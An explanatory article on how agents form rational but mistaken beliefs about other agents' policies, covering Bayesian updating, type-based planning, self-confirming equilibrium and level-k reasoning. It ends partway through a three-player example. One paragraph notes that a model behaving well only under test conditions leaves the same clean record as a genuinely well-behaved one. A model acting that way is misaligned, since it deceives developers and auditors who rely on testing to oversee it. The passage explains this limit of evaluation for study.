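# Rational but incorrect beliefs about other agents' policies in multi-agent AI systems

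## What is a rational but incorrect belief about another agent's policy?

In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a program that sets prices, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. When several agents share an environment, the best choice for one usually depends on what the others will do. Each agent therefore has a reason to predict the others, but often has little evidence beyond their past behaviour.

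A belief about another agent's policy is rational but incorrect when it follows properly from the evidence but is false. This can happen when the evidence is thin, or when it fits several explanations and the most likely one happens to be false. More careful reasoning does not correct such a belief.

### Policies and beliefs

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does, or with what probability it does each thing, in every situation it could face. It covers situations that have not come up, so a record of the agent's behaviour shows only part of it. Modelling another agent, as *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) describes it, means forming beliefs about that agent's policy from observations of its behaviour. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model more widely, as any function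 that takes in part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction. The prediction might concern the other agent's next action, its goals, or a rough class such as "aggressive".

The belief itself is a set of probabilities spread over candidate policies. Each candidate is a type. The prior is the probability of a type before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that the evidence would have had if that type were the true one. (The name is confusing, as Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, remarks: the "likelihood" of a hypothesis is not how likely the hypothesis is.) Bayes' rule connects the three:

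$$\text{posterior of a type} = \frac{\text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}}{\text{sum of prior} \times \text{likelihood over all types}}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents this step, conditionalization, as rationally required for anyone who becomes certain of new evidence that they had previously given a probability above zero.

A belief about another agent's policy is rational if it follows from the holder's prior and evidence by correct updating, whether or not the prior was sensible. It is correct if it gives the other agent's actions their true probabilities, both in familiar situations and in ones nobody has observed yet. A belief can meet either condition without meeting the other, because the first concerns how the holder reached the belief and the second concerns what the other agent would do.

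A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff given an agent's belief about the others. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, calls a player subjectively rational if it plays a best response, and calls its belief correct only if it exactly matches the strategy the others actually play. A player can therefore be subjectively rational while holding an incorrect belief.

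### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Researchers often study such beliefs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects). In a repeated game, a player can make its later moves depend on what the other did earlier, so defecting now may leave the defector's later payoffs unchanged or reduce them greatly, depending on the other player's policy. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) summarises past research on repeated games as showing that cooperation depends heavily on what players believe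 about each other's strategies, and that the existence of a stable cooperative arrangement is not enough to produce much cooperation.

### A worked example: cooperator or grim

Agent A takes over from a predecessor after ten rounds of a thirty-round game. Both sides cooperated in all ten. A considers two possible types for the other player, B: a cooperator, which always cooperates, and a grim player, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects in every remaining round. Based on experience with similar opponents, A assigns a prior probability of 0.6 to the cooperator and 0.4 to the grim player.

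A should learn nothing from the log. A cooperator would have produced those ten rounds with probability 1, and so would a grim player, since nobody defected against it. The posterior for the cooperator is 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6, the same as the prior. A thousand rounds of mutual cooperation would not change it.

If A defects in all twenty rounds, it earns 20 × 5 = 100 points against a cooperator, but only 24 against a grim player: 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nineteen. The cautious plan is to cooperate for nineteen rounds and defect in the last, when B can no longer retaliate. That earns 19 × 3 + 5 = 62 points against either type.

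| A's plan for the last 20 rounds | B is a cooperator | B is grim | Expected payoff at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect from now on | 100 | 24 | 69.6 |
| Cooperate, then defect in the last round | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Defecting at once is A's best response because, at these odds, each round earlier that A first defects adds 0.4 points to its expected total. With this prior, A would have defected in the first round if it had been playing then. But if B is grim, A gets 24 points when it could have had 62.

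In that case, A correctly believed that B would cooperate for as long as A did. A's error was to give a probability of 0.6 to B cooperating after a defection, when the true probability was 0. The error concerned only a situation that had never arisen, which game theorists call off-path. If B had been a cooperator, A's 0.6 would strictly have been incorrect too, because the true probability would have been 1. That error would have been harmless, because A would have done the same thing if it had been certain.

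The agent's choice depends on its prior. Both plans earn one unpunished 5 against a grim player, so they differ only in the other rounds, where defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a grim player, while cooperating earns 3 against either. The plans have equal expected value when the probability of a cooperator is exactly one half, however many rounds remain. An agent with the priors reversed, 0.4 for the cooperator and 0.6 for grim, would read the same log and update just as correctly, but it would value immediate defection at 54.4 and choose to wait.

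The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) works through the same pair of types in a ten-round game with different payoffs (−1 each for mutual cooperation, −3 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defects, 0 for the defector and −5 for the other). With even priors, cooperating first has an expected return of −9 and defecting first −13.5, so the agent cooperates. With a prior of 0.8 on the cooperator, the returns become −5.8 and −5.4, so it defects. The agent has not seen any moves in either case. It is easy to forget how much such a belief depends on its prior once there is a long, reassuring log of play.

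### Three things that "rational" can mean

Calling A rational could mean that it updated its belief correctly or that it acted optimally on the belief it had. An agent can do either without the other, so neither its actions nor its payoff reliably shows whether it updated correctly. Suppose A wrongly reads the ten cooperative rounds as strong evidence of good nature, when the log favours neither type, and raises its probability that B is a cooperator to 0.95. A still defects at once, as it would have if it had updated correctly. Or suppose A updates correctly, keeps the probability at 0.6, and cooperates because of an arithmetic error. This lowers its expected score by 7.6 points, but if B is grim, A scores 38 points more than it would have by defecting.

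Economic theory often combines rational belief revision with rational choice. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) describes the "rational learners" of the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who hold probabilistic beliefs about their opponents' strategies, revise them by Bayes' rule, and choose whatever maximises their expected payoff over the rest of the game. This description does not require their initial beliefs to be true.

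The third meaning concerns evidence that the agent could get but does not. The agent with the reversed priors cooperates for nineteen rounds and never finds out what B is. If B would have cooperated regardless, the agent forgoes 38 points. Its only available test is to defect, which sets off the very punishment it is meant to detect. Albrecht and colleagues discuss this trade-off as "value of information". The agent weighs what an action would reveal about the other agent, and how it could use that knowledge, against the ways the action may worsen the other agent's future behaviour.

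In the cooperator-or-grim case, A soon learns B's type for certain after defecting once, but the knowledge no longer affects A's choice, because defecting is then the best reply to both a cooperator and a grim player that has been provoked. If A could instead learn B's type before defecting, for example by reading its code, A would score 100 points against a cooperator and 62 against a grim player, an average of 84.8 at the original priors. That is 15.2 more than A expects without the information, so A should give up at most 15.2 points for the inspection. If the inspection would take more than that, A should decline it, and may then rationally keep an incorrect belief about B.

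### Where rational errors come from

Four sources account for most of these errors.

- There may be too little data. A player that cooperates at random nine times in ten will cooperate in five straight rounds with a probability of about 0.59, and nobody watching only those rounds could tell it from an unconditional cooperator.
- The data may fit several policies, as in the example. Clifton's own case is a person who turns down unfair offers in a bargaining game. The person may dislike unfairness as such, or may be building a reputation for toughness, and if both motives predict the same refusals, no number of refusals will separate them.
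- The true policy may be missing from the set that the agent considers. An agent that assumes a stationary environment, as the players do in one version of the model in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), has no place in its beliefs for an opponent that retaliates.
- The policy may change, or its owner may conceal it. Albrecht and Stone note that early modelling methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid the added complexity of tracking changes. Concealment is a matter of incentive: Clifton points out that agents will sometimes deliberately behave so that others cannot work out their private information.

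More observation of the same kind cures only the first of these reliably.

A rational but incorrect belief differs from an error of reasoning, in which the agent has the information it needs but misuses it. For example, the agent might miscount the log, ignore a type it had itself listed, or treat evidence that fits two types equally as support for one of them. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether a perfect reasoner with the same prior and evidence would hold the same belief. If it would, better reasoning won't help, and the agent needs different evidence, a wider set of types or another prior.

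In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an incorrect belief is rational. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter language model play thirty-round games, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against five fixed policies. The model did not know which policy it faced and saw at most the last ten rounds. Against the grim player, it gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the stage of the game. Tirapongprasert and colleagues caution that a low probability on the true type "is not always an inference error", because several types can produce the same ten rounds. For example, a grim player whose opponent has never defected behaves exactly like a cooperator.

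Their results against tit-for-tat, the policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, look more like bad reasoning. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model's final identification was wrong, it had reached the right one earlier in its written reasoning and then abandoned it without any new evidence. That figure probably overstates how often the model reasoned badly, because ten rounds of mutual defection fit tit-for-tat, a provoked grim player and an unconditional defector equally well. In some of those rounds, the right identification was therefore only a guess.

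### Who holds such beliefs

An artificial agent holds beliefs about another agent's policy whenever its choices depend on a prediction of that agent's behaviour. *Opponent Modeling and Value of Information in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent that learns by trial and error must infer its opponent's strategy from the history of moves. Some agents store explicit probabilities over a list of opponent types. Others, including neural networks, may have no such list, and their "beliefs" are then shorthand for the predictions on which their actions depend. Researchers can sometimes measure these predictions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning after each sentence, asked it a multiple-choice question about the opponent, and read the probabilities it assigned to the five answers.

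People hold such beliefs about AI systems too. A developer who sees a model behave well in testing has to predict what it will do with real users. An outside auditor has to make the same prediction, often with less access. Both are in the same position as A with the log. If one policy behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only under test conditions, a clean test record is equally likely under both, so it should not change the developer's confidence about which policy the model has.

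## How does an agent infer another agent's policy from its behaviour?

An agent can infer another agent's policy by listing candidate policies, checking how well each one predicted the other agent's past actions, and updating each candidate's probability. It can then plan against all the candidates, weighted by probability. Researchers call this the type-based method. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) sets out a general version of it and works out when the resulting beliefs are correct.

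The method's main advantage is speed. As Albrecht and Stone explain, an agent that builds a model of an unfamiliar agent from scratch may need many observations before the model is useful. If the agent's list of types already includes the right one, or one close enough, it can often pick that type out after seeing only a few actions.

### Types, updating and planning

A type can be any program that takes in the history of an interaction and returns a probability for each action open to the other agent. It may react to what the first agent does and learn during play. Experts can write types by hand, and software can generate them from the rules of a game or extract them from records of past behaviour. Because every type is a complete policy, it also predicts behaviour in situations that have never come up. The history contains nothing that could confirm these predictions, so they depend on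 the expert or software that supplied the type.

The agent updates the probability of each type θ by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the type gave to the other agent's actions, b, at each step so far, and the posterior is proportional (∝) to the prior P(θ) times this product:

$$\Pr(\theta \mid H) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi(b_\tau \mid H_\tau, \theta)$$

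Here H is the whole history, H_τ is the history up to step τ, and π is the probability that the type assigns to an action.

Suppose two robots, A and B, keep meeting in a narrow corridor. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they block each other. A thinks B is either a left-keeper, which goes left with probability 0.9, or a coin-flipper, which goes left with probability 0.5. A starts out considering the two types equally likely, then sees B go left, left and right.

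| B's move | Probability under left-keeper | Probability under coin-flipper | A's posterior for left-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Left | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

The move to the right outweighs the two moves before it, because a coin-flipper was five times as likely to make it. A now expects B to go left next time with probability 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.66, so A should keep left.

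In the corridor A only has to think one meeting ahead. When B's later behaviour depends on what A does now, A has to plan further, and for this Albrecht and colleagues use an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). The name joins John Harsanyi's theory of games with unknown types to Richard Bellman's method for planning over time. With two agents and an environment that does not change, HBA values each of its possible actions a as follows:

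$$E(a \mid H) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid H) \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid H, \theta)\,\Big[u(a,b) + \gamma \max_{a'} E(a' \mid H')\Big]$$

To evaluate an action a, HBA considers every type the other agent might have and every action b that type might choose. For each combination, it adds the immediate payoff u(a,b) to the value of the best continuation from the extended history H′, discounting later payoffs by a factor γ between 0 and 1. It weights each sum by the probability of that type and action, then adds up the results. HBA chooses the action with the highest total.

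HBA also recomputes its posterior inside each imagined future, so its estimate for an action includes the value of the information that the action would reveal. This works properly only if B's true type is on the list. It also takes a lot of computation. If each agent has two actions, every step of planning multiplies the number of possible futures by four, and ten steps give more than a million. Practical versions therefore stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the futures.

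### Three ways of turning evidence into a posterior

Albrecht and colleagues call the formula that multiplies action probabilities the product posterior. If B's type never changes and is on A's list, and A gave every listed type a prior above zero, then A's predictions of future play come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. This result extends a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer to environments whose state changes.

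A may predict correctly in this sense and still not know B's type. The result covers only play that can occur given A's own choices, so as long as A cooperates, it doesn't ensure that A learns whether B is a cooperator or grim. Defecting may not reveal B's type either. In one of the paper's examples, B cooperates after A cooperates, but whenever A defects, B may switch to permanent defection, with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. If B switches after A's first defection, A's probability for the 0.5 type rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on.

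The product posterior can break down when B's type changes during play. In a corridor version of another of the paper's examples, A lists two types, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, and B's type is drawn at random before each meeting, with equal probability. Once B has gone each way at least once, the product for each type contains a zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and A is left without a belief about B's type.

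The sum posterior adds up the action probabilities where the product posterior multiplies them. In this example, the always-left type's probability is the fraction of meetings in which B has gone left. If B has gone left in 52 of 100 meetings, the type gets 0.52, and over time the figure settles at the correct 0.5. But the sum posterior can fail in a case that the product posterior handles. Suppose that B always goes left, and A's two types are always-left and a coin-flipper. Each meeting adds 1 to the first type's total and 0.5 to the second's, so A assigns two thirds to always-left and one third to the coin-flipper however long it watches, whereas the product posterior would converge on always-left.

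Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true mix of types if two quantities fall to zero over time. Average overlap measures how far the types agree on the actions that B takes, and average stochasticity measures how random the types are. Both range from 0 to 1, and in the always-left case they are 0.75 and 0.5. Stochasticity may fall on its own if the types are learning programs that experiment less as they improve. Albrecht and colleagues argue that the designer should keep overlap low, since two types that behave almost identically waste computation anyway.

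When there are several other agents, their types may also depend on one another. For example, two robots might never choose the same side, although each goes left half the time. The sum posterior treats them separately and gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations, two of which never occur. A correlated posterior avoids this by multiplying the probabilities across agents at each step before adding over steps. It is correct under the same two conditions as the sum posterior, but it has to track every combination of types. With five other agents and ten types each, there are 100,000 combinations, whereas the sum posterior needs only 50 totals.

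Neither additive form is Bayes' rule in the usual sense, because a sum of action probabilities is not the probability of the history. An agent that stays at two thirds after a thousand moves to the left has not updated rationally on its own hypotheses. An agent can also handle changing types by keeping the product and adding a type that switches. The product posterior failed in the earlier example because A's list of types left out B's actual behaviour. A coin-flipper type describes B exactly, and if A had listed it, A would have been certain of it as soon as B had moved in both directions.

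### How much the prior matters

The prior can matter even when a few observations can change a belief a lot. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested its effect in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. Both players liked the same outcome best in 21 of the games, but not in the other 57. HBA always had ten types to choose from, including the true one. Depending on the experiment, the types were leader, follower and trigger strategies; decision trees; or small neural networks. Simulated evolution produced the trees and networks.

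HBA played against three kinds of opponent. The first was a randomly generated type, which it played for 100 rounds. The other two tried to learn HBA's behaviour over 10,000 rounds. One was a "fictitious player", which predicts HBA's next action from how often it took each action in the past. The other was a variant that keeps separate frequencies for each preceding pair of moves.

The researchers compared ten automatic priors:

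- The uniform prior gave all types the same probability.
- The random prior put almost all the probability on a randomly chosen half of the types.
- Four value priors favoured types according to a measure of how play would go if HBA responded optimally. The utility prior used HBA's own payoff, the Stackelberg prior the other player's payoff, the welfare prior their sum, and the fairness prior their product.
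- Four further priors used the same measures, but chose the probabilities to limit the loss from planning against one type when another was the true one.

The value priors could strongly favour some types over others, because they raised each measure to the tenth power. If HBA could expect 15 points over the opening rounds against one type and 12 against another, the utility prior would make the first type about nine times as probable as the second.

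The prior affected HBA's long-run payoffs with every class of types, opponents and games, and many of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. This happened even though HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases in under twenty. By then, opening moves based on incorrect beliefs had already influenced the other player, whose replies influenced HBA's next moves, so different priors could lead play to settle into different patterns.

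Planning far enough ahead could reduce the prior's effect, because HBA could recover from a bad start and steer play back towards higher payoffs. At intermediate depths, planning further ahead sometimes increased the effect. Two types may behave alike for the next few moves and differ only later. A short-sighted agent then opens the same way whatever its prior. An agent that plans a little further ahead takes the later difference into account, so its opening depends on its prior, but it may not plan far enough to recover if that opening is bad.

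The utility prior consistently raised HBA's own payoff compared with the uniform prior, while the Stackelberg prior raised the other player's payoff, total welfare and fairness. The random prior made no consistent difference, so concentrating probability on fewer types does not explain the gains. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to optimism, because HBA opened as though it faced an opponent it would do well against, and play sometimes developed as if it did. Those types were no more likely to be true. HBA earned more because of the moves the priors led to, so a high payoff is poor evidence that a prior was accurate. Optimism was fairly safe in these experiments because the true type was always among those HBA considered, and HBA could soon correct itself.

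### A posterior only ranks the types on the list

The probabilities in a posterior add up to one even if none of the types is true. When one type's probability approaches one, this shows only that the other types on the list have predicted much worse.

Suppose that robot B repeats a fixed cycle of left, left, right, but A still considers only the left-keeper and the coin-flipper. B's moves in each cycle have a probability of 0.081 under the left-keeper hypothesis and 0.125 under the coin-flipper hypothesis, so the odds shift towards the coin-flipper with every cycle. After thirty meetings A is about 99% sure that B chooses at random, although B is completely predictable. A continues to keep left because it thinks B is barely more likely to go left than right. It gets past B in two meetings out of three, but would have passed every time if it had known the cycle.

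A cannot detect the problem from its posterior, which looks just as it would if B really did flip a coin. To find out whether the leading type is accurate, A has to compare that type's predictions with B's moves directly, for instance with the statistical test that Albrecht and colleagues develop for rejecting a hypothesised type.

### When wrong types do no harm

An agent can sometimes still act optimally when the types it considers possible for other agents are wrong. Albrecht and colleagues study tasks that reward only completion. They compare an ideal version of HBA, which is always given the other agents' true types, with an ordinary version that relies on its beliefs. The ordinary version counts as optimal if it is at least as likely as the ideal version to finish by any given deadline.

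They prove that this holds if the two versions are linked by a probabilistic bisimulation, a concept from automatic software checking. This means the situations in the task can be sorted into groups so that the two versions start in the same group, finished situations are never grouped with unfinished ones, and from any group both versions have the same probability of moving to each other group. The two versions need not choose the same actions or make the same predictions as long as the task unfolds in the same way.

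For example, suppose B alternates left and right, starting with left, and A's task is to match B once. If the only type A considers for B repeats left, right, right, its predictions are correct only half the time in the long run. But A goes left in the first round and finishes immediately, just as an agent with perfect knowledge would. If the only type A considers instead repeats right, left, A chooses the wrong side every time and never finishes, even though it expects to succeed each time.

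The result is more useful to a designer than to an agent during an interaction, because software needs the true types to check whether a bisimulation exists. A designer who knows which agents a robot might meet can run the check in advance, but the robot cannot run it on an unfamiliar agent. The result also concerns finishing a task, so it does not carry over directly to games like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents receive payoffs every round.

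### Beliefs about the other agent's beliefs

B may also be modelling A, in which case B's next action may depend on what it believes about A. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) handles this by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment and so assigns probabilities to the possible states. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also assigns probabilities to models of the other agent, and those models can include the other agent's beliefs.

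Their example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. When two agents play, the tiger's position is drawn afresh whenever either of them opens a door, so anything heard before then no longer helps to locate it. A therefore has to estimate whether B is about to open a door, which depends on what B has probably heard and how sure that has made B of the tiger's position. After each step, A updates its beliefs about the tiger and considers what B may have observed and how B would have updated its own beliefs.

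To avoid endlessly nested beliefs, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build them up in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on. If each level includes M models, an agent at level *l* has to solve on the order of M to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. An agent may still fail to predict an opponent that uses more levels than it does.

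Level-k reasoning is a simpler scheme, which *S Equilibrium* (2023) credits to Stahl and Wilson and to Nagel in the 1990s. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) defines a level-0 agent as one that acts without reasoning about its opponents, and a level-k agent as one that best-responds to the belief that all the others are at level k−1. Suppose many people each name a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, they average 50, so a level-1 player names about 33 and a level-2 player about 22.

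When two level-k reasoners meet, at most one of them can be right about the other's level, since each one above level 0 assumes that it is exactly one level ahead. In the number game, a level-2 player among other level-2 players names 22 when the winning number is about 15. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) notes that a level-k agent may do badly against an opponent at any level other than k−1. The related cognitive hierarchy model relaxes the assumption by letting an agent believe that others are a mixture of all the lower levels. Albrecht and Stone cite an estimate from human play that people reason about 1.5 levels deep on average. *CHBench* (2025) fits the same levels to language models and describes each model's strategic reasoning as a mixture of up to four.

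### Beliefs inside trained networks

Many learning agents never list types or compute a posterior. Instead, another part of the agent, such as a neural network that estimates the value of each action, encodes how others behave. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling. It lets the agent learn prediction and planning jointly. But an explicit model is easier to inspect, and different planning programs can use it. With an implicit model, the agents encountered in training serve as a prior, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network which policies training has in effect ruled out.

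Recent systems often combine the two by training a separate part to predict the opponent. The agent in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) sees only part of its surroundings and estimates the probability that its opponent is heading for each location. It learns to make these estimates from where opponents actually ended up, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses them to choose actions.

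Language models can predict an opponent's behaviour without further training. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), one model uses the record of past negotiations to simulate the opponent, so that the negotiating agent can predict how the opponent might respond to an offer. The method models only the opponent's average behaviour over time, in effect treating the opponent as unchanging. If an opponent conceded easily in its first ten negotiations and refused everything in the next ten, the average would wrongly describe it as moderately flexible throughout.

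A more capable model does not necessarily do better against an opponent that adapts. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), language models played a seeker-hider game against an opponent that models how another agent learns. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the larger model predicted its opponent badly or predicted it well but chose a poor reply.

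*RevengeBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can reconstruct another agent's policy as a working program from that agent's behaviour. The systems have to choose policies to play against the agent, and the situations that arise depend on that choice, so they cannot just present it with a situation of their choosing and record its response.

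## Why can further observation leave a wrong belief in place?

More observation corrects a wrong belief only if the agent sees something unlikely under that belief, which may never happen. An agent that expects to do badly in some situation will avoid it, so it never finds out what the other agent would have done there. Even if an agent sees every relevant situation many times, the two explanations it is choosing between may predict the same behaviour in all of them.

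### The entry game

In the entry game, one firm, the entrant, decides each year whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, already serves. The entrant earns 1 if it stays out. If it enters, it earns 2 if the incumbent yields and −1 if the incumbent fights, for example by cutting its prices. If the entrant believes the incumbent will fight with probability q, its expected payoff from entering is 2(1 − q) − q, or 2 − 3q, which is better than staying out only if q is below one third.

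Suppose the incumbent would always yield, but the entrant puts the probability of a fight at 0.5 because half the incumbents in similar markets have fought. The entrant expects to earn 0.5 points by entering and 1 by staying out, so it stays out and earns 1, as expected. After a year it has seen nothing that bears on how this incumbent treats entrants, so its belief is still 0.5 and it stays out again. Over twenty years it earns 20 points when it could have earned 40. The entrant's hypotheses included the true one all along, unlike those of an agent that never considered the truth.

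An entrant that was too optimistic would soon discover its mistake. If it put the probability of a fight at 0.2 and the incumbent always fought, it would enter, lose money and leave. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) draws the same contrast for governments. The economist Robert Lucas had warned that a pattern estimated under one government policy may break down when the policy changes. A government that adopts a bad policy because it trusted such a pattern sees the policy fail, but one that rejects a good policy because of a false belief (a "superstition", in the paper's terms) gets no data on that policy.

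### Self-confirming equilibrium

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave this kind of stable error its name. A self-confirming equilibrium meets two conditions:

1. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about how the others play.
2. Those beliefs are correct on-path, that is, in the situations that arise when everyone follows their strategy.

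Players can repeat a self-confirming equilibrium forever without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs, even if some of their beliefs about situations that never arise are false. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player best-responds to what the others would really do. We can also describe it as each player best-responding to their beliefs, with those beliefs correct in every situation, whether or not it arises. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

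If an entrant stays out because it wrongly believes the incumbent would fight, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, since the entrant would gain by entering. An outside observer could not distinguish this from the Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent really would fight. The second case is an equilibrium because a policy of fighting does not lower the incumbent's payoff as long as nobody enters. The self-confirming equilibrium requires only a mistake that nobody has discovered. The Nash equilibrium requires a player that would hurt itself to punish another, which is why Fudenberg and Levine, discussing a similar model of tax policy, find it the less convincing of the two.

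Battigalli (2025), in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, gives a two-player example with an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. The first player's payoffs are those of the entry game with 1 added to each, so a safe action pays 2 and a risky one pays 3 or 0 depending on the other player. But the two players now move at the same time, and the first player sees only its own payoff. The second player has one action that is better for it whatever the first player does, and that action makes the risky choice pay 3. The first player therefore takes the risk in the only Nash equilibrium. If it believes the bad action has a probability above one third, though, it plays safe. The second player still acts in every round, but the first player receives 2 either way and can't tell which action the other took, so further play doesn't correct its belief.

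Battigalli proves that self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide when each player learns its own payoff and its own action does not affect how much it learns about the others. In another of his examples, three firms each produce 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 6 minus total output. Suppose two of the firms produce one unit each. The third would earn 1 by doing the same, but if it believes that the others produce two units each, it expects to lose 1 by producing one unit, so it produces nothing. Its profit is then zero whatever the others do, so if it saw only its profit, it would never discover its mistake. If it could see the market price of 4, it could work out that the others produce only two units in total.

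### When a test is worth its cost

The entrant could enter once to learn how the incumbent responds. Suppose the incumbent either always yields or always fights, so one entry reveals which. Suppose also that the entrant discounts payoffs by a factor d each year, so a point next year is worth d points now.

The test costs the entrant an expected 1 − (2 − 3q) = 3q − 1 points in the first year. If the incumbent fights, the entrant goes back to staying out and loses nothing more. If the incumbent yields, which the entrant expects with probability 1 − q, the entrant gains an extra point in every later year. That stream is worth d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d), today. Testing pays if

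$$(1-q)\,\frac{d}{1-d} > 3q-1, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad d > \frac{3q-1}{2q}.$$

| Entrant's probability of a fight | Expected cost of the test | Testing pays if d is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 0.995 |

On these assumptions, an entrant that gives fighting a probability of 0.9 and has a discount factor of 0.9 is right not to test its belief. It would give up 1.7 points for an expected gain of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If the incumbent would yield, the entrant stays wrong forever, without having updated badly or acted against its own interests.

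When results are noisy, one entry may not settle everything, and even an agent willing to test may draw the wrong conclusion. Fudenberg and Levine simulated an agent choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a new one that yields either 1 or −1, with 10,000 runs for each setting. They measured how much of the time the agent used the better action, giving less weight to later periods. When the agent expected the new action to average −0.2 and the true average was +0.2, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 never tried it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent tried it but used it for only about 51% of the discounted time, because it gave up permanently if the first trial failed, which happens four times in ten. A more pessimistic agent, which expected an average of −0.5 when the true average was +0.5, never tried the new action at either discount factor.

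False optimism also did harm in these simulations. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that expected +0.2 when the truth was −0.2 used the better action, here the safe one, for only 39% of the discounted time. It always learned eventually, but it took a while to give up the bad action. For patient agents, an optimistic error can therefore do more harm than a pessimistic one of the same size, even though only the pessimistic error can last forever.

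Small tests can also mislead. In another model from the same paper, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor. With a monopoly, each unit of investment is worth 1 to the country and 2 to the investor. Without one, it is worth 3 to the country and 1 to the investor. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency sees total welfare of 0 in the country that refused and 3 or 6 in a country that grants a monopoly, so it keeps recommending monopolies. If both countries refused, the investor would still invest and welfare would be 4 in each. More data from cases where one country refuses would only strengthen the agency's wrong conclusion about what happens when both do.

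Very patient players experiment enough to learn how others respond to their own deviations, but Fudenberg and Levine report that false beliefs about play two or more steps off the path of play can persist however patient the players are. A player who would move only after someone else's deviation seldom gets the chance to experiment, and would seldom have a use for what it learned.

### Two players who disagree about a third

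With three players, wrong beliefs can produce an outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows, even when everybody sees every move. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015), in *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium*, credit the first example of a non-Nash outcome to Fudenberg and David Kreps in 1988. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, analyse a version of the Fudenberg and Kreps game. The example below uses that version with a made-up story and payoffs.

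Firms A and B run a joint venture. A decides whether to continue or end it, and if A continues, B then faces the same choice. If both continue, each gets 1. If either ends it, an arbitrator awards 3 to one firm and nothing to the other. The arbitrator does not know which firm ended the venture, so its policy is a single probability p of ruling for A.

A is willing to continue only if arbitration would give it at most 1 on average, so 3p ≤ 1 and p is at most one third. B is willing to continue only if 3(1 − p) ≤ 1, so p is at least two thirds. In a Nash equilibrium both firms would respond to the true p, and no value of p satisfies both conditions, so no Nash equilibrium has both firms continuing for certain.

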